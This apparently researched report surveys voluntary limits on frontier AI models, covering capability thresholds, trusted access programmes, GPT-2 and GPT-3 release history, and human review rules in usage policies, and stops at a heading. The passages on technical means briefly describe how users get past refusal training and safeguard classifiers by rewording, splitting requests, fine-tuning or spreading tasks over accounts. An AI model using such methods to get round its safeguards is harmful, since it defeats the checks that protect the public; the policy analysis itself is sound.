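# Voluntary limits on frontier AI models: capability ceilings, restricted versions and human review rules, and their effect on deployment

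## What developers limit, and where the limits reach their customers

Voluntary limits on frontier AI models are restrictions that developers place on these models, and on the people and businesses that use them, without being legally required to. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those in OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. There are three kinds of limits. A capability ceiling is a level of capability beyond which a developer commits not to train, use or release a model, either at all or until stated conditions are met. A restricted version is a model, or a setting of a model, that only approved users can access. A human review rule requires a person to check an AI output or make a decision before the output takes effect.

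Ceilings and restricted versions mostly address rare but very large harms. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, focuses on help with weapons of mass destruction, sophisticated cyberattacks, and models that act or carry out AI research on their own. Human review rules address more common harms that affect one person at a time, such as a wrong diagnosis or an unfairly refused loan.

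### From the training run to the end user

A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model produces useful text and code. Staff then test it and often use it inside the company before anyone outside sees it. The developer usually releases the model through its own app, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The model itself stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude through their cloud platforms, as do some coding tools. A downstream customer is a business or person that builds a product or service on someone else's model. That customer's own users may not know which model they are using.

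A usage policy sets out a developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs: people using the app, developers using the API, customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and end users of products that include Claude.

Each company between a developer and a customer, though, reduces what the developer can see. Anthropic runs a scheme that blocks fewer requests from security professionals, and by default it wants its staff to be able to review the automated safety flags that members trigger. Amazon's platform, Bedrock, does not yet support such reviews. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the scheme is therefore open on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from data retention, which can use it under zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no record of requests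 and answers. A customer's choice of cloud supplier can thus determine whether it can join the scheme.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November, require a platform to get OpenAI's permission before it gives third parties direct access to OpenAI models. An application that only uses a model to power its own features does not need permission.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without the developer's permission or supervision, so limits that depend on monitoring traffic or checking accounts don't work on downloaded copies.

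### Where each limit acts

A capability ceiling limits a model before it reaches customers. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. They then add the safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. A threshold becomes a ceiling only if work must stop there. OpenAI came close to applying a ceiling in 2026, when it slowed development of its Astra model after finding significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Customers cannot apply for access to a model held back by a ceiling, so they keep building with the models already on sale.

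Shortly after that slowdown, OpenAI offered vetted partners GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security research that refuses less often. This is a restricted version (or gated variant), meaning the limit applies at the point of access. Developers usually offer these versions through a trusted access programme, which checks who a user is and what the work is for, then gives approved users fewer refusals or a more capable model. OpenAI calls its programme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for attacks on systems the user has permission to test.

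Developers can restrict a model through a setting as well as by offering a separate model. GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests when the customer has Blue approval, but the newer GPT-6.2 Sol keeps its standard safeguards until the customer has Red approval. A Blue customer who upgrades may therefore find that the newer model refuses more security requests.

Human review rules apply last, after the model has answered. For advice and decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment, Anthropic requires that a qualified person with the authority to change the output review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it or becomes a decision. The rule governs only what the customer does with the answer, so it applies even to good answers from the ordinary public model.

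### Four technical means

Apart from contracts, developers have four technical ways to enforce a limit. They can remove an ability from the model, train the model to refuse, filter its traffic, or vet its users. The four are easy to confuse because a blocked user sees much the same thing in each case, but they fail in very different ways. The Frontier Model Forum documents weaknesses in all of them.

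Developers can remove an ability so that the model cannot help even when it complies with a request. They filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to erase specific knowledge afterwards, a technique called unlearning. But much of this material is also useful, such as data about pathogens, which helps with vaccines as well as weapons. A model can also sometimes piece together a dangerous method from harmless sources, and a user may restore the missing knowledge by including it in a request or by training the model further on a small set of examples. In 2025 the Forum reported that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment.

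Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not remove its ability to fulfil them. Developers show the model examples of good refusals and reward the answers they prefer, which changes how it responds to a plain request for, say, bomb-making instructions. Users get around this by rewording the request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. If users can train the model further, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo the refusals. Too much refusal training makes a model refuse ordinary medical questions as well.

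Filtering uses a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or diverts those it flags as dangerous. A less capable fallback model may answer a diverted request. A stricter classifier catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. An attacker can try to evade the classifier by spreading a task over several accounts.

Vetting users addresses a problem that the other means cannot solve, which is that some requests, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, are as useful to attackers as to defenders or researchers. BreachLock (2026), a company that sells penetration testing, concedes that in its own trade a model cannot distinguish legitimate from illegitimate use by the prompt alone. Developers therefore check who is asking. Users give up some privacy as a result, and every approved account becomes worth stealing, so developers also ask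 about passwords and devices.

OpenAI's own figures suggest that refusals and filters can keep much of a model's ability from users. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of requests for advanced attack tasks, such as getting past a login system, according to UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow*. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model on which OpenAI built it, completed 1.5 per cent, or 2 per cent with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber also had extra training in security, so the gap does not measure refusals alone. Still, Sol's 1.5 per cent rate looks much more like the result of refusals than of a lack of skill.

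### What "voluntary" means

These limits are voluntary for the developer because no law compels it to set them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, for example, ties the company's risk assessment practices to pledges that AI companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Some laws can make a promise enforceable once a company has published it. A developer can also vary its own rules for particular customers. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its use restrictions for certain government customers, and OpenAI grants selected partners exceptions case by case.

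For the customer there is little that is voluntary about it, beyond the choice to buy. Anthropic's terms for schools show the usual mechanism: they incorporate the usage policy by reference, so that a breach of the policy is a breach of contract, and they oblige the customer to help Anthropic verify who it is and how it uses the service. The addendum that OpenAI attaches to its trusted access programme is a good deal harsher. False information on the application form counts as a material breach, and so does failing to report a change. OpenAI may suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If somebody misuses the customer's credentials and a third party claims damages, the customer pays, and the liability limits in the main agreement do not protect it. (Government bodies that cannot lawfully accept the indemnity are exempt from it.)

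Technical control works faster than any of this because it requires no dispute or proof of a breach. Even after OpenAI approves access, Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator must turn it on for particular people or projects. Anthropic limits its middle tier to 75 users by default. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down. OpenAI tells applicants that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

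### Two customers of one model

Suppose two startups build on Claude Opus 5.5. One sells penetration testing, attacking clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses before real attackers do. The other sells software that screens loan applications for banks. If a capability ceiling led Anthropic to hold back its next model, both companies would have to ship products on the current one, even if they had told investors otherwise.

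The limits affect the testing firm while it is still building a prototype. Claude will review code and help patch known flaws, but a classifier is likely to block a request for a working exploit. This can happen even though the firm is following the usage policy, which expressly allows testing that the system's owner has authorised. Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

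It can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, where penetration testing belongs to the middle of three tiers, Red Team Access. Anthropic asks a testing firm for one proof of standing in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public register of software flaws. A smaller firm with nothing of the kind needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
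- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

A six-month-old start-up is too new to meet the requirements on that list, however good its people are. Its quickest way to get access may be to find a flaw and be credited for it. It must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

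Approval then covers only the firm's own code and systems. Work for clients needs a second application for each service. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives finished, reviewed work. In October 2026 it was not reviewing any products for clients to run themselves. By early December it had opened applications for constrained products, in which customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, but only for Defense Access, the lowest tier. The start-up therefore has no evident way to sell an automated penetration-testing tool that uses the special access. For now it can operate as a consultancy, which is harder to scale than the business it may have planned.

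Firms that switched to OpenAI would still face the problem. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use, and firms that want to serve customers must apply to its partner scheme, the *Daybreak Defense Network*, which accepts both managed services and tightly bounded product integrations. OpenAI does not guarantee admission or give a timetable. The scheme's listed partners include Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

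None of this affects the lending firm, since Anthropic's examples of programmes with adjusted safeguards are in cybersecurity and the life sciences, not payslip processing. The firm meets a limit later, when it designs the step between the model's answer and the bank's decision. Anthropic treats approving or denying a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a creditworthiness assessment for such a decision as high-risk uses. A qualified person must review the output before the bank acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for loans, so even a straightforward approval needs a reviewer.

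To comply with the rule, the firm needs to have a screen where a loan officer can see and overturn the recommendation, wording for the notice to applicants, and a contract clause requiring the bank to supply the officer, all before it ships the product. Alternatively, it can design the product to fall outside the rule, which does not cover a fixed formula in which the model exercises no judgement about the individual. A product that uses Claude only to copy income figures into the bank's own formula is probably exempt.

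Until recently the firm might not have had to meet these requirements. Anthropic's 2025 policy update limited them to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses, so a company selling assessments to banks could reasonably have considered itself exempt. The present policy, in effect since 12 November 2026 according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, applies to anyone who uses Claude to make such a recommendation. OpenAI also forbids automating high-stakes actions in credit without human review, but gives less detail about who the reviewer must be.

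The two firms differ most in enforcement. A classifier can block the testing firm's request as it is made. With the loan, Anthropic may see the request and the answer, but it cannot tell from them whether a bank officer considered the recommendation or approved it without thought. Anthropic can suspend a customer it suspects of cheating, but for grounds to suspect one it depends largely on what the firm and the bank choose to tell it.

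## 2019 to 2025: from staged release to written thresholds

The limits that both start-ups run into trace back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but declined to release it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in readable English, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam and phishing. These are much less severe than the weapons and large cyberattacks that developers now have in mind when they hold a model back.

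### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI at first published only the smallest version, and kept back the full model's parameters, its training data and its training code. The rest of the family followed over nine months:

- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May 2019: 355 million
- August 2019: 774 million
- November 2019: 1.5 billion, the full model.

(OpenAI's early posts give the first two as 117 and 345 million.) In May the company began to call this staged release. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, the aim was to leave time between releases to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also knew other groups could build the same thing, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first.

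Outside partners tested the larger versions of GPT-2 before the public got them. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. But the release of the 774-million version in August had already raised the baseline for that comparison, so each stage made the next one easier to justify.

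A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then generate propaganda for them. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9 per cent.

In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases. This is weak evidence either way. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and the result would look the same whether the delay had given people time to prepare or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

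Many researchers were skeptical from the start of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the reaction among academics in language processing as largely negative, with some calling the model nothing special. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some saw the decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up.

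The delay also depended on other developers. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of its peers cooperated. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest versions of Grover, a similar model, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its own model. According to CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He later changed his mind, but two recent graduates of Brown University published a full-size copy in August. OpenAI still kept to its timetable, saying that it wanted to give other developers a complete test case.

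Staged release by model size did not last. OpenAI released its next model only through an API, and developers now stage access mainly by who the user is.

### GPT-3 and the review before launch

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, to outside developers in June 2020 through its first commercial API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model. The company needed revenue, few organisations could afford to run a model that large, and an API let it cut off uses that turned out to be harmful. It could not do this with GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

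Developers first had to apply to a private beta, and OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications by September. Acceptance only allowed them to experiment. Before an app could go live, it had to pass a production review, in which OpenAI asked whether the use was one it supported, how risky and open-ended the app was, who the end users were and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. Open-endedness counted heavily against an app, so one that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt was a poor candidate for approval. Limits on topic or length helped, as did keeping a person in the loop.

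OpenAI's pre-launch review was a real hurdle for a small company. OpenAI treated an application as live once more than five people, including colleagues, received its outputs, according to *Going live*, a chapter in Packt's developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* (Tingiris, 2021). A firm that launched without approval could lose its API key immediately and without warning, and might lose access permanently. Tingiris advised readers to study OpenAI's guidelines before putting much time into an application, since only the review would settle whether OpenAI would allow it. He expected the book's sample application, which answered questions from a fixed file of answers, to fall under "almost-always approvable".

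OpenAI also enforced its rules against products that were already running. The game designer Jason Rohrer had used GPT-3 to build Project December, a service that let users create their own chatbots. One man made a bot that imitated his dead fiancée. In 2021, The Algorithmic Bridge reports, OpenAI told Rohrer that to stay online he had to remove the option to build custom chatbots, filter sensitive topics, and monitor users' conversations for toxic language. Removing custom chatbots would have taken away the service's main appeal. Futurism describes Rohrer's choice as diluting the project or shutting it down, and on 1 September he posted that he had received the "death sentence" of his own chatbot, Samantha, by email.

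OpenAI then removed its controls on access to GPT-3 in steps. OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a free content filter. More than 300 applications had already been using GPT-3 that March, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI continued to review applications before launch for almost another year. According to the changelog of its usage policies, from 25 October 2022 developers no longer had to wait for an answer after submitting an application, and on 9 November OpenAI stopped asking them to register applications at all. Three weeks later it launched ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot that its reviewers had discouraged others from building.

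Automated monitoring replaced the review, as OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Whisper* confirmed in March 2023. OpenAI argued that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble. It is plainly less trouble for developers, but whether it prevents more misuse is hard to check from outside. Under the old rules, a customer might wait for permission, but it knew whether OpenAI approved before it hired staff and signed clients. Since 2022, a customer has been able to launch the same day but may find out afterwards that OpenAI objects.

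Microsoft, which licensed GPT-3 in 2020, restricted access for longer. Under its Limited Access policy, customers had to register, describe their intended use and accept restrictions on it before they could use sensitive services. Microsoft applied the policy to facial recognition from June 2022 and then to its Azure OpenAI Service, which sold OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. At first only customers with a Microsoft account team could qualify, which favoured large companies. Microsoft later dropped registration for ordinary use of the models, but still required it from customers who wanted to weaken the content filters or switch off abuse monitoring. The trusted access programmes of 2026 similarly control who can use a model with fewer safeguards.

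### Arguments for and against the gate

Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, supplied the theory behind these arrangements. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes between having a model's file, which lets people copy and alter it, and using the model as a tool, which doesn't require having the file. Publishing the file lets people do both, but a developer who keeps it on its own servers can let people use the model for some purposes and not others.

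Such a developer needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what, but they do little without controls on modification and reproduction. These stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy from its answers.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot get the same result by publishing some information and withholding the rest. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about its offensive replies and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose, good or bad. Developers also cannot take back published information or stop recipients from passing it on. For these reasons Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions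 OpenAI released were worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and OpenAI could not control how people used or changed them after release.

His main example of the alternative was OpenAI's review of how people used GPT-3. OpenAI sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, such as extracting keywords, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could watch traffic, block offenders and change the rules as it learned more.

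Restricting access in these ways leaves a great deal of power with the company that owns the server, as Solaiman (2023) argues in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. Irene Solaiman was lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report before she moved to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. She describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted (use through a website or app), API, downloadable and fully open. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can study and audit it better, but its developer loses control over misuse. Closed systems leave the important choices to a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, whose products then carry their values to other countries. Even a filter for sexual content involves such a choice, because cultures differ on what is acceptable.

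Solaiman found that developers had moved towards more closed releases after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open, while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. She notes that powerful models may call for more caution, but also that large companies were the ones that could afford to build them.

Solaiman also doubts that gating access always works. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the parameters, and somebody leaked the parameters after 12 days. A developer also cannot see whether approved users share a login or a screen. She still thinks gating is worthwhile because it keeps some people out even when others get past it.

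In response to the concern about power, Shevlane argues that the company need not decide alone. Governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, just as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He also argues that open release spreads power less than its defenders suppose. People who download a model can use it, but they have no say over how others do. Many AI tools also help people who already have authority. An employee, for example, cannot put the boss under surveillance at work just because the software is freely available.

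The second reply counters the claim that openness automatically makes power more equal, but it doesn't show that gated access does. For that, Shevlane has to rely on the first reply, which described institutions that did not exist. OpenAI set the categories for GPT-3, judged the applications and decided Rohrer's case by itself.

The effect on research is easier to document. OpenAI ran an academic access programme for GPT-3, which had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020. It initially admitted very few researchers and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI was thus choosing who could study its model and, to some extent, what they studied. Shevlane proposes a technical remedy in which researchers send the developer a tool that examines the inside of the model, and the developer runs it and returns the results. That would help, but it would still depend on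 the developer's consent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, goes further and proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published something unflattering. Developers have since adopted much of Shevlane's technical scheme, but they still mostly decide for themselves who gets access.

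### Thresholds in writing

Structured access covers how to control a model once it is on offer, but not when a model becomes too dangerous to offer, or even to train. In 2023 the leading developers began to define that point in advance, in written policies based on capability thresholds.

Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out AI Safety Levels (ASL), based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that show an early ability to act on their own. Each level had a security standard to prevent theft of the model and a deployment standard to prevent its misuse. Anthropic promised to test models during training, at every fourfold increase in effective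 computing power, and to pause if their abilities outpaced its safeguards. A revision in October 2024 made the tests and safeguards more flexible but kept the promise to pause. Anthropic largely withdrew that promise when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, which graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under the framework, "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". Models that scored "high" after safeguards could still be developed further, but those that scored "critical" could not.

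In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this rule with one that dropped the low and medium grades and no longer expressed the limit as a score after safeguards. OpenAI first judged whether a model had reached High or Critical capability, then separately judged whether its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If they did, OpenAI could release a High model. In biology, High meant that a model could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical model also needed adequate safeguards during development, and OpenAI had to halt development until it had specified them.

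The change was smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rule also allowed OpenAI to sell a model with dangerous abilities if refusals and filters brought its score down to medium. OpenAI gave up the fixed grade, which outsiders could at least look for in its published reports. The new test depended more on whether the company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group, thought the safeguards were good enough.

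Two other changes loosened the policy more clearly. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and left it to measures such as its usage policies. It also reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

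Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels, and the first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company planned tests to give early warning before a model became dangerous. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind could pause development or deployment, or respond in other ways, such as running more precise tests. A revision in September 2025 added a level for harmful manipulation, a few months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework.

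| Policy | When work must stop | When safeguards are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | Training pauses if a model reaches a level whose security standard Anthropic cannot meet | A model at ASL-3 may go on sale once both ASL-3 standards are met |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release above "medium" after safeguards; no further development above "high" | Models that score "medium" or below after safeguards may go on sale |
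| OpenAI, April 2025 | Development halts at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A High model may go on sale with sufficient safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2025 | A hold is one possible response if safeguards are not ready | A model at a critical capability level may go on sale with suitable safeguards |

Only the middle column contains capability ceilings, and the developer can lift each one by building better safeguards. The developer also writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and can amend the policy. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a similar pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

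### The first activations

The rules that visibly changed products in 2025 were those that required safeguards. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 standards for the first time. It did so as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out through testing, as it had for earlier models. To prevent theft, it added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which made a file as large as the model harder to copy out. It also added classifiers to stop people from using the model for help with such weapons.

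Most customers would not have noticed a difference, because Opus 4 went on general sale the same day and the classifiers covered a narrow set of topics. The classifiers were more likely to affect a biotechnology firm, whose ordinary work involves questions about pathogens and toxins. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards. A firm without that status could use Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day under the older ASL-2 standard.

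In September Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.5, which many more customers used for everyday work, under ASL-3. The company acknowledged that the classifiers sometimes flagged harmless content but said it had halved the rate of false alarms since May. Users whose conversations were cut off could continue with Sonnet 4, an early example of a fallback model.

OpenAI first rated a model High in biology and chemistry on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI, too, acted as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under the 2023 rule it would have had to argue that safeguards brought the risk down to medium, but the new rule let it rate the model High and start selling it to subscribers that day. The safeguards included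 training the model to refuse dual-use requests in biology and a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model checked them for dangerous content. Subscribers who repeatedly sought dangerous help risked losing their accounts, but the new rating made little visible difference to those who used the more capable product for other things.

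For businesses that build on OpenAI's models, the larger change came in August, when the company gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same High rating and sold it through the API. OpenAI could see a customer's requests but not which of the customer's users had sent them, so it introduced a safety identifier, a code that the customer's software uses to label each end user. If OpenAI saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend that the customer adopt the identifier, and it could withdraw the model if the customer declined. A firm outside biology could now have to change its software because of a few users' requests. OpenAI also opened a special access programme that gave vetted life science organisations a less restricted version.

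## Human review rules in usage policies, 2020 to 2026

In November 2022, OpenAI stopped reviewing customers' applications before launch and instead relied on customers' contractual promises to provide human review. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also put their rules in terms that customers accept.

### How the wording changed

In February 2023 OpenAI added more specific rules for industries it considered high-risk. That year's policy allowed products to give tailored legal or financial advice only if a qualified person reviewed it, and barred them from telling people whether they had a particular illness. OpenAI's 2024 policy for API developers banned automated decisions in areas such as credit, employment, housing and insurance, with no exception for decisions a person had checked. By October 2025 OpenAI had replaced this ban with a requirement for human review, prohibiting "automation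 of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review".

Google made a similar change. An early version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* banned automated decisions in areas that affect people's rights or well-being, such as finance, employment and healthcare. The current text, last modified on 17 December 2024, bans them only if they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and nobody supervises them. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update simplified the language and added no new policies. Google may always have tolerated supervised decisions, but customers could not have learned that from the old wording. The change matters commercially because customers can run products that the old wording ruled out, although supervision makes them more expensive to run.

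In October 2025 OpenAI prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, as the law firm Baker Donelson reported in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), this was mostly a change of wording, and ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, although some lawyers had celebrated the change as an end to legal advice from ChatGPT. The November 2026 text is clearer about whom the rule binds. It covers "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others, so a company that sells an AI lease adviser with no lawyer involved breaks the rule, but a tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease does not.

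OpenAI also replaced "decisions" with "actions" in 2026, and defined these to include transactions and submissions. This matters for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent that files someone's benefits claim has not decided anything about that person, but a mistake on the form could still cost them money. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* covered only decisions, but by April 2025 its replacement covered actions too.

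Anthropic has changed the scope of its human review rule several times. An early policy required businesses in sensitive fields to have content "reviewed by a qualified professional in that field" before it reached consumers. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* then created a category of high-risk use cases, including products that affect healthcare decisions and legal guidance, and the new requirements applied from June 2024. The company exempted dealings between businesses in 2025 and ended that exemption in November 2026.

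The 2026 rewrite also dropped the requirement that the reviewer be a professional. The reviewer now needs only the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one for the work, so an experienced loan officer would qualify. According to ConductAtlas, the earlier disclosure clause required a notice at the start of each session, which suits a chatbot but doesn't reach a loan applicant who never talks to one. Customers must now disclose the use of AI to anyone who receives the advice or is the subject of the decision.

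### The current rules compared

Microsoft applies one code of conduct to all business customers of its AI services. Meta publishes an acceptable use policy with its open-weight models. The April 2025 version for Llama 4 has no general human review rule.

| Developer and date of text | What the text requires or forbids | Who the person must be | Must customers tell those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
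| Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | A qualified person must "meaningfully review" a recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it | Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one | Yes |
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | No "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review" | Unspecified for actions; a licensed professional for advice that requires a licence | No general duty |
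| Google, 17 December 2024 | No seriously detrimental automated decisions "without human supervision" | Unspecified | No general duty |
| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | No consequential decisions or actions "without appropriate human oversight" | Unspecified | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 4), April 2025 | No unlicensed practice of professions such as law and medicine | A licence holder, for those professions | Only about known dangers of the system |

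Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all name law, health, insurance, employment and housing in their human review rules, and each covers credit either by name or under finance. Microsoft instead defines its rule by the effects of a decision, such as a consequential impact on someone's legal position, finances or job opportunities. None of the current policies exempts business-to-business products.

Anthropic's list of 11 areas is the most detailed, and it covers some routine software. Changing a worker's shifts counts as an employment decision, so if a scheduling tool uses Claude's judgement to move a named employee from Tuesday to Saturday, a manager must check the change. The list also covers insurance pricing, so an insurer that lets Claude set the premium, instead of using a fixed formula, cannot offer instant quotes.

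The policies also differ on favourable decisions. Google's rule covers only decisions that harm someone's rights, so a bank could approve loans automatically and send only refusals to its staff. Anthropic waives review for favourable outcomes, such as paying an insurance claim in full, but not for partial payments or conditional approvals. OpenAI's rule covers any step that "materially" affects a person's interests and has no written waiver for favourable outcomes. On a literal reading, an insurer that uses Claude to pay claims in full automatically would have to add a reviewer if it switched to an OpenAI model.

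Some uses are prohibited or need the developer's approval even when a person reviews the output. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to suggest whom the police should investigate or charge, even if officers check the suggestion. OpenAI requires its own approval for law enforcement and national security uses, including any that involve force. In *Using Operator in line with our policies*, OpenAI also tells users of ChatGPT agent not to automate stock trades, with no exception for supervised trades.

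### Approving, supervising and hearing appeals

"Human in the loop" can describe three different arrangements. A person can approve each output before it takes effect, supervise a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong, or review a decision after the person affected objects.

Anthropic requires a person to approve each output used for advice or decisions. If Claude recommends refusing a tenant, someone at the letting agency must review the recommendation before the agency acts on it. Of the three arrangements, only this one has a person consider every case, so the cost of review rises in proportion to the number of cases.

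For machines, Anthropic requires supervision instead, because nobody could approve each movement of a robot arm in time. A qualified person must be able to watch the arm and stop it at any moment. The arm must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Claude, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits such as maximum speed and force. Microsoft similarly requires customers who build autonomous systems to give people the means to monitor the system's decisions, detect anomalies and intervene, especially before sensitive or irreversible actions.

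Supervision requires fewer staff because one person can watch many cases, but it works only if that person can spot problems in time to stop them. A robot arm moving towards a colleague is easy to notice, but a supervisor watching a dashboard of loan refusals would have to open the file to tell a wrong refusal from a correct one. Google's word "supervision" leaves unclear whether watching the dashboard is enough.

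None of the five developers requires customers to offer an appeal. OpenAI and Google have appeal procedures, but these are for users the companies themselves have penalised, not for people turned down by a customer's product. Microsoft requires customers to give users a way to report problems and to respond reasonably to those reports, but this does not give users a right to a new decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation goes further, allowing people subject to certain fully automated decisions to demand human intervention and contest the result.

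### Ten thousand claims a day

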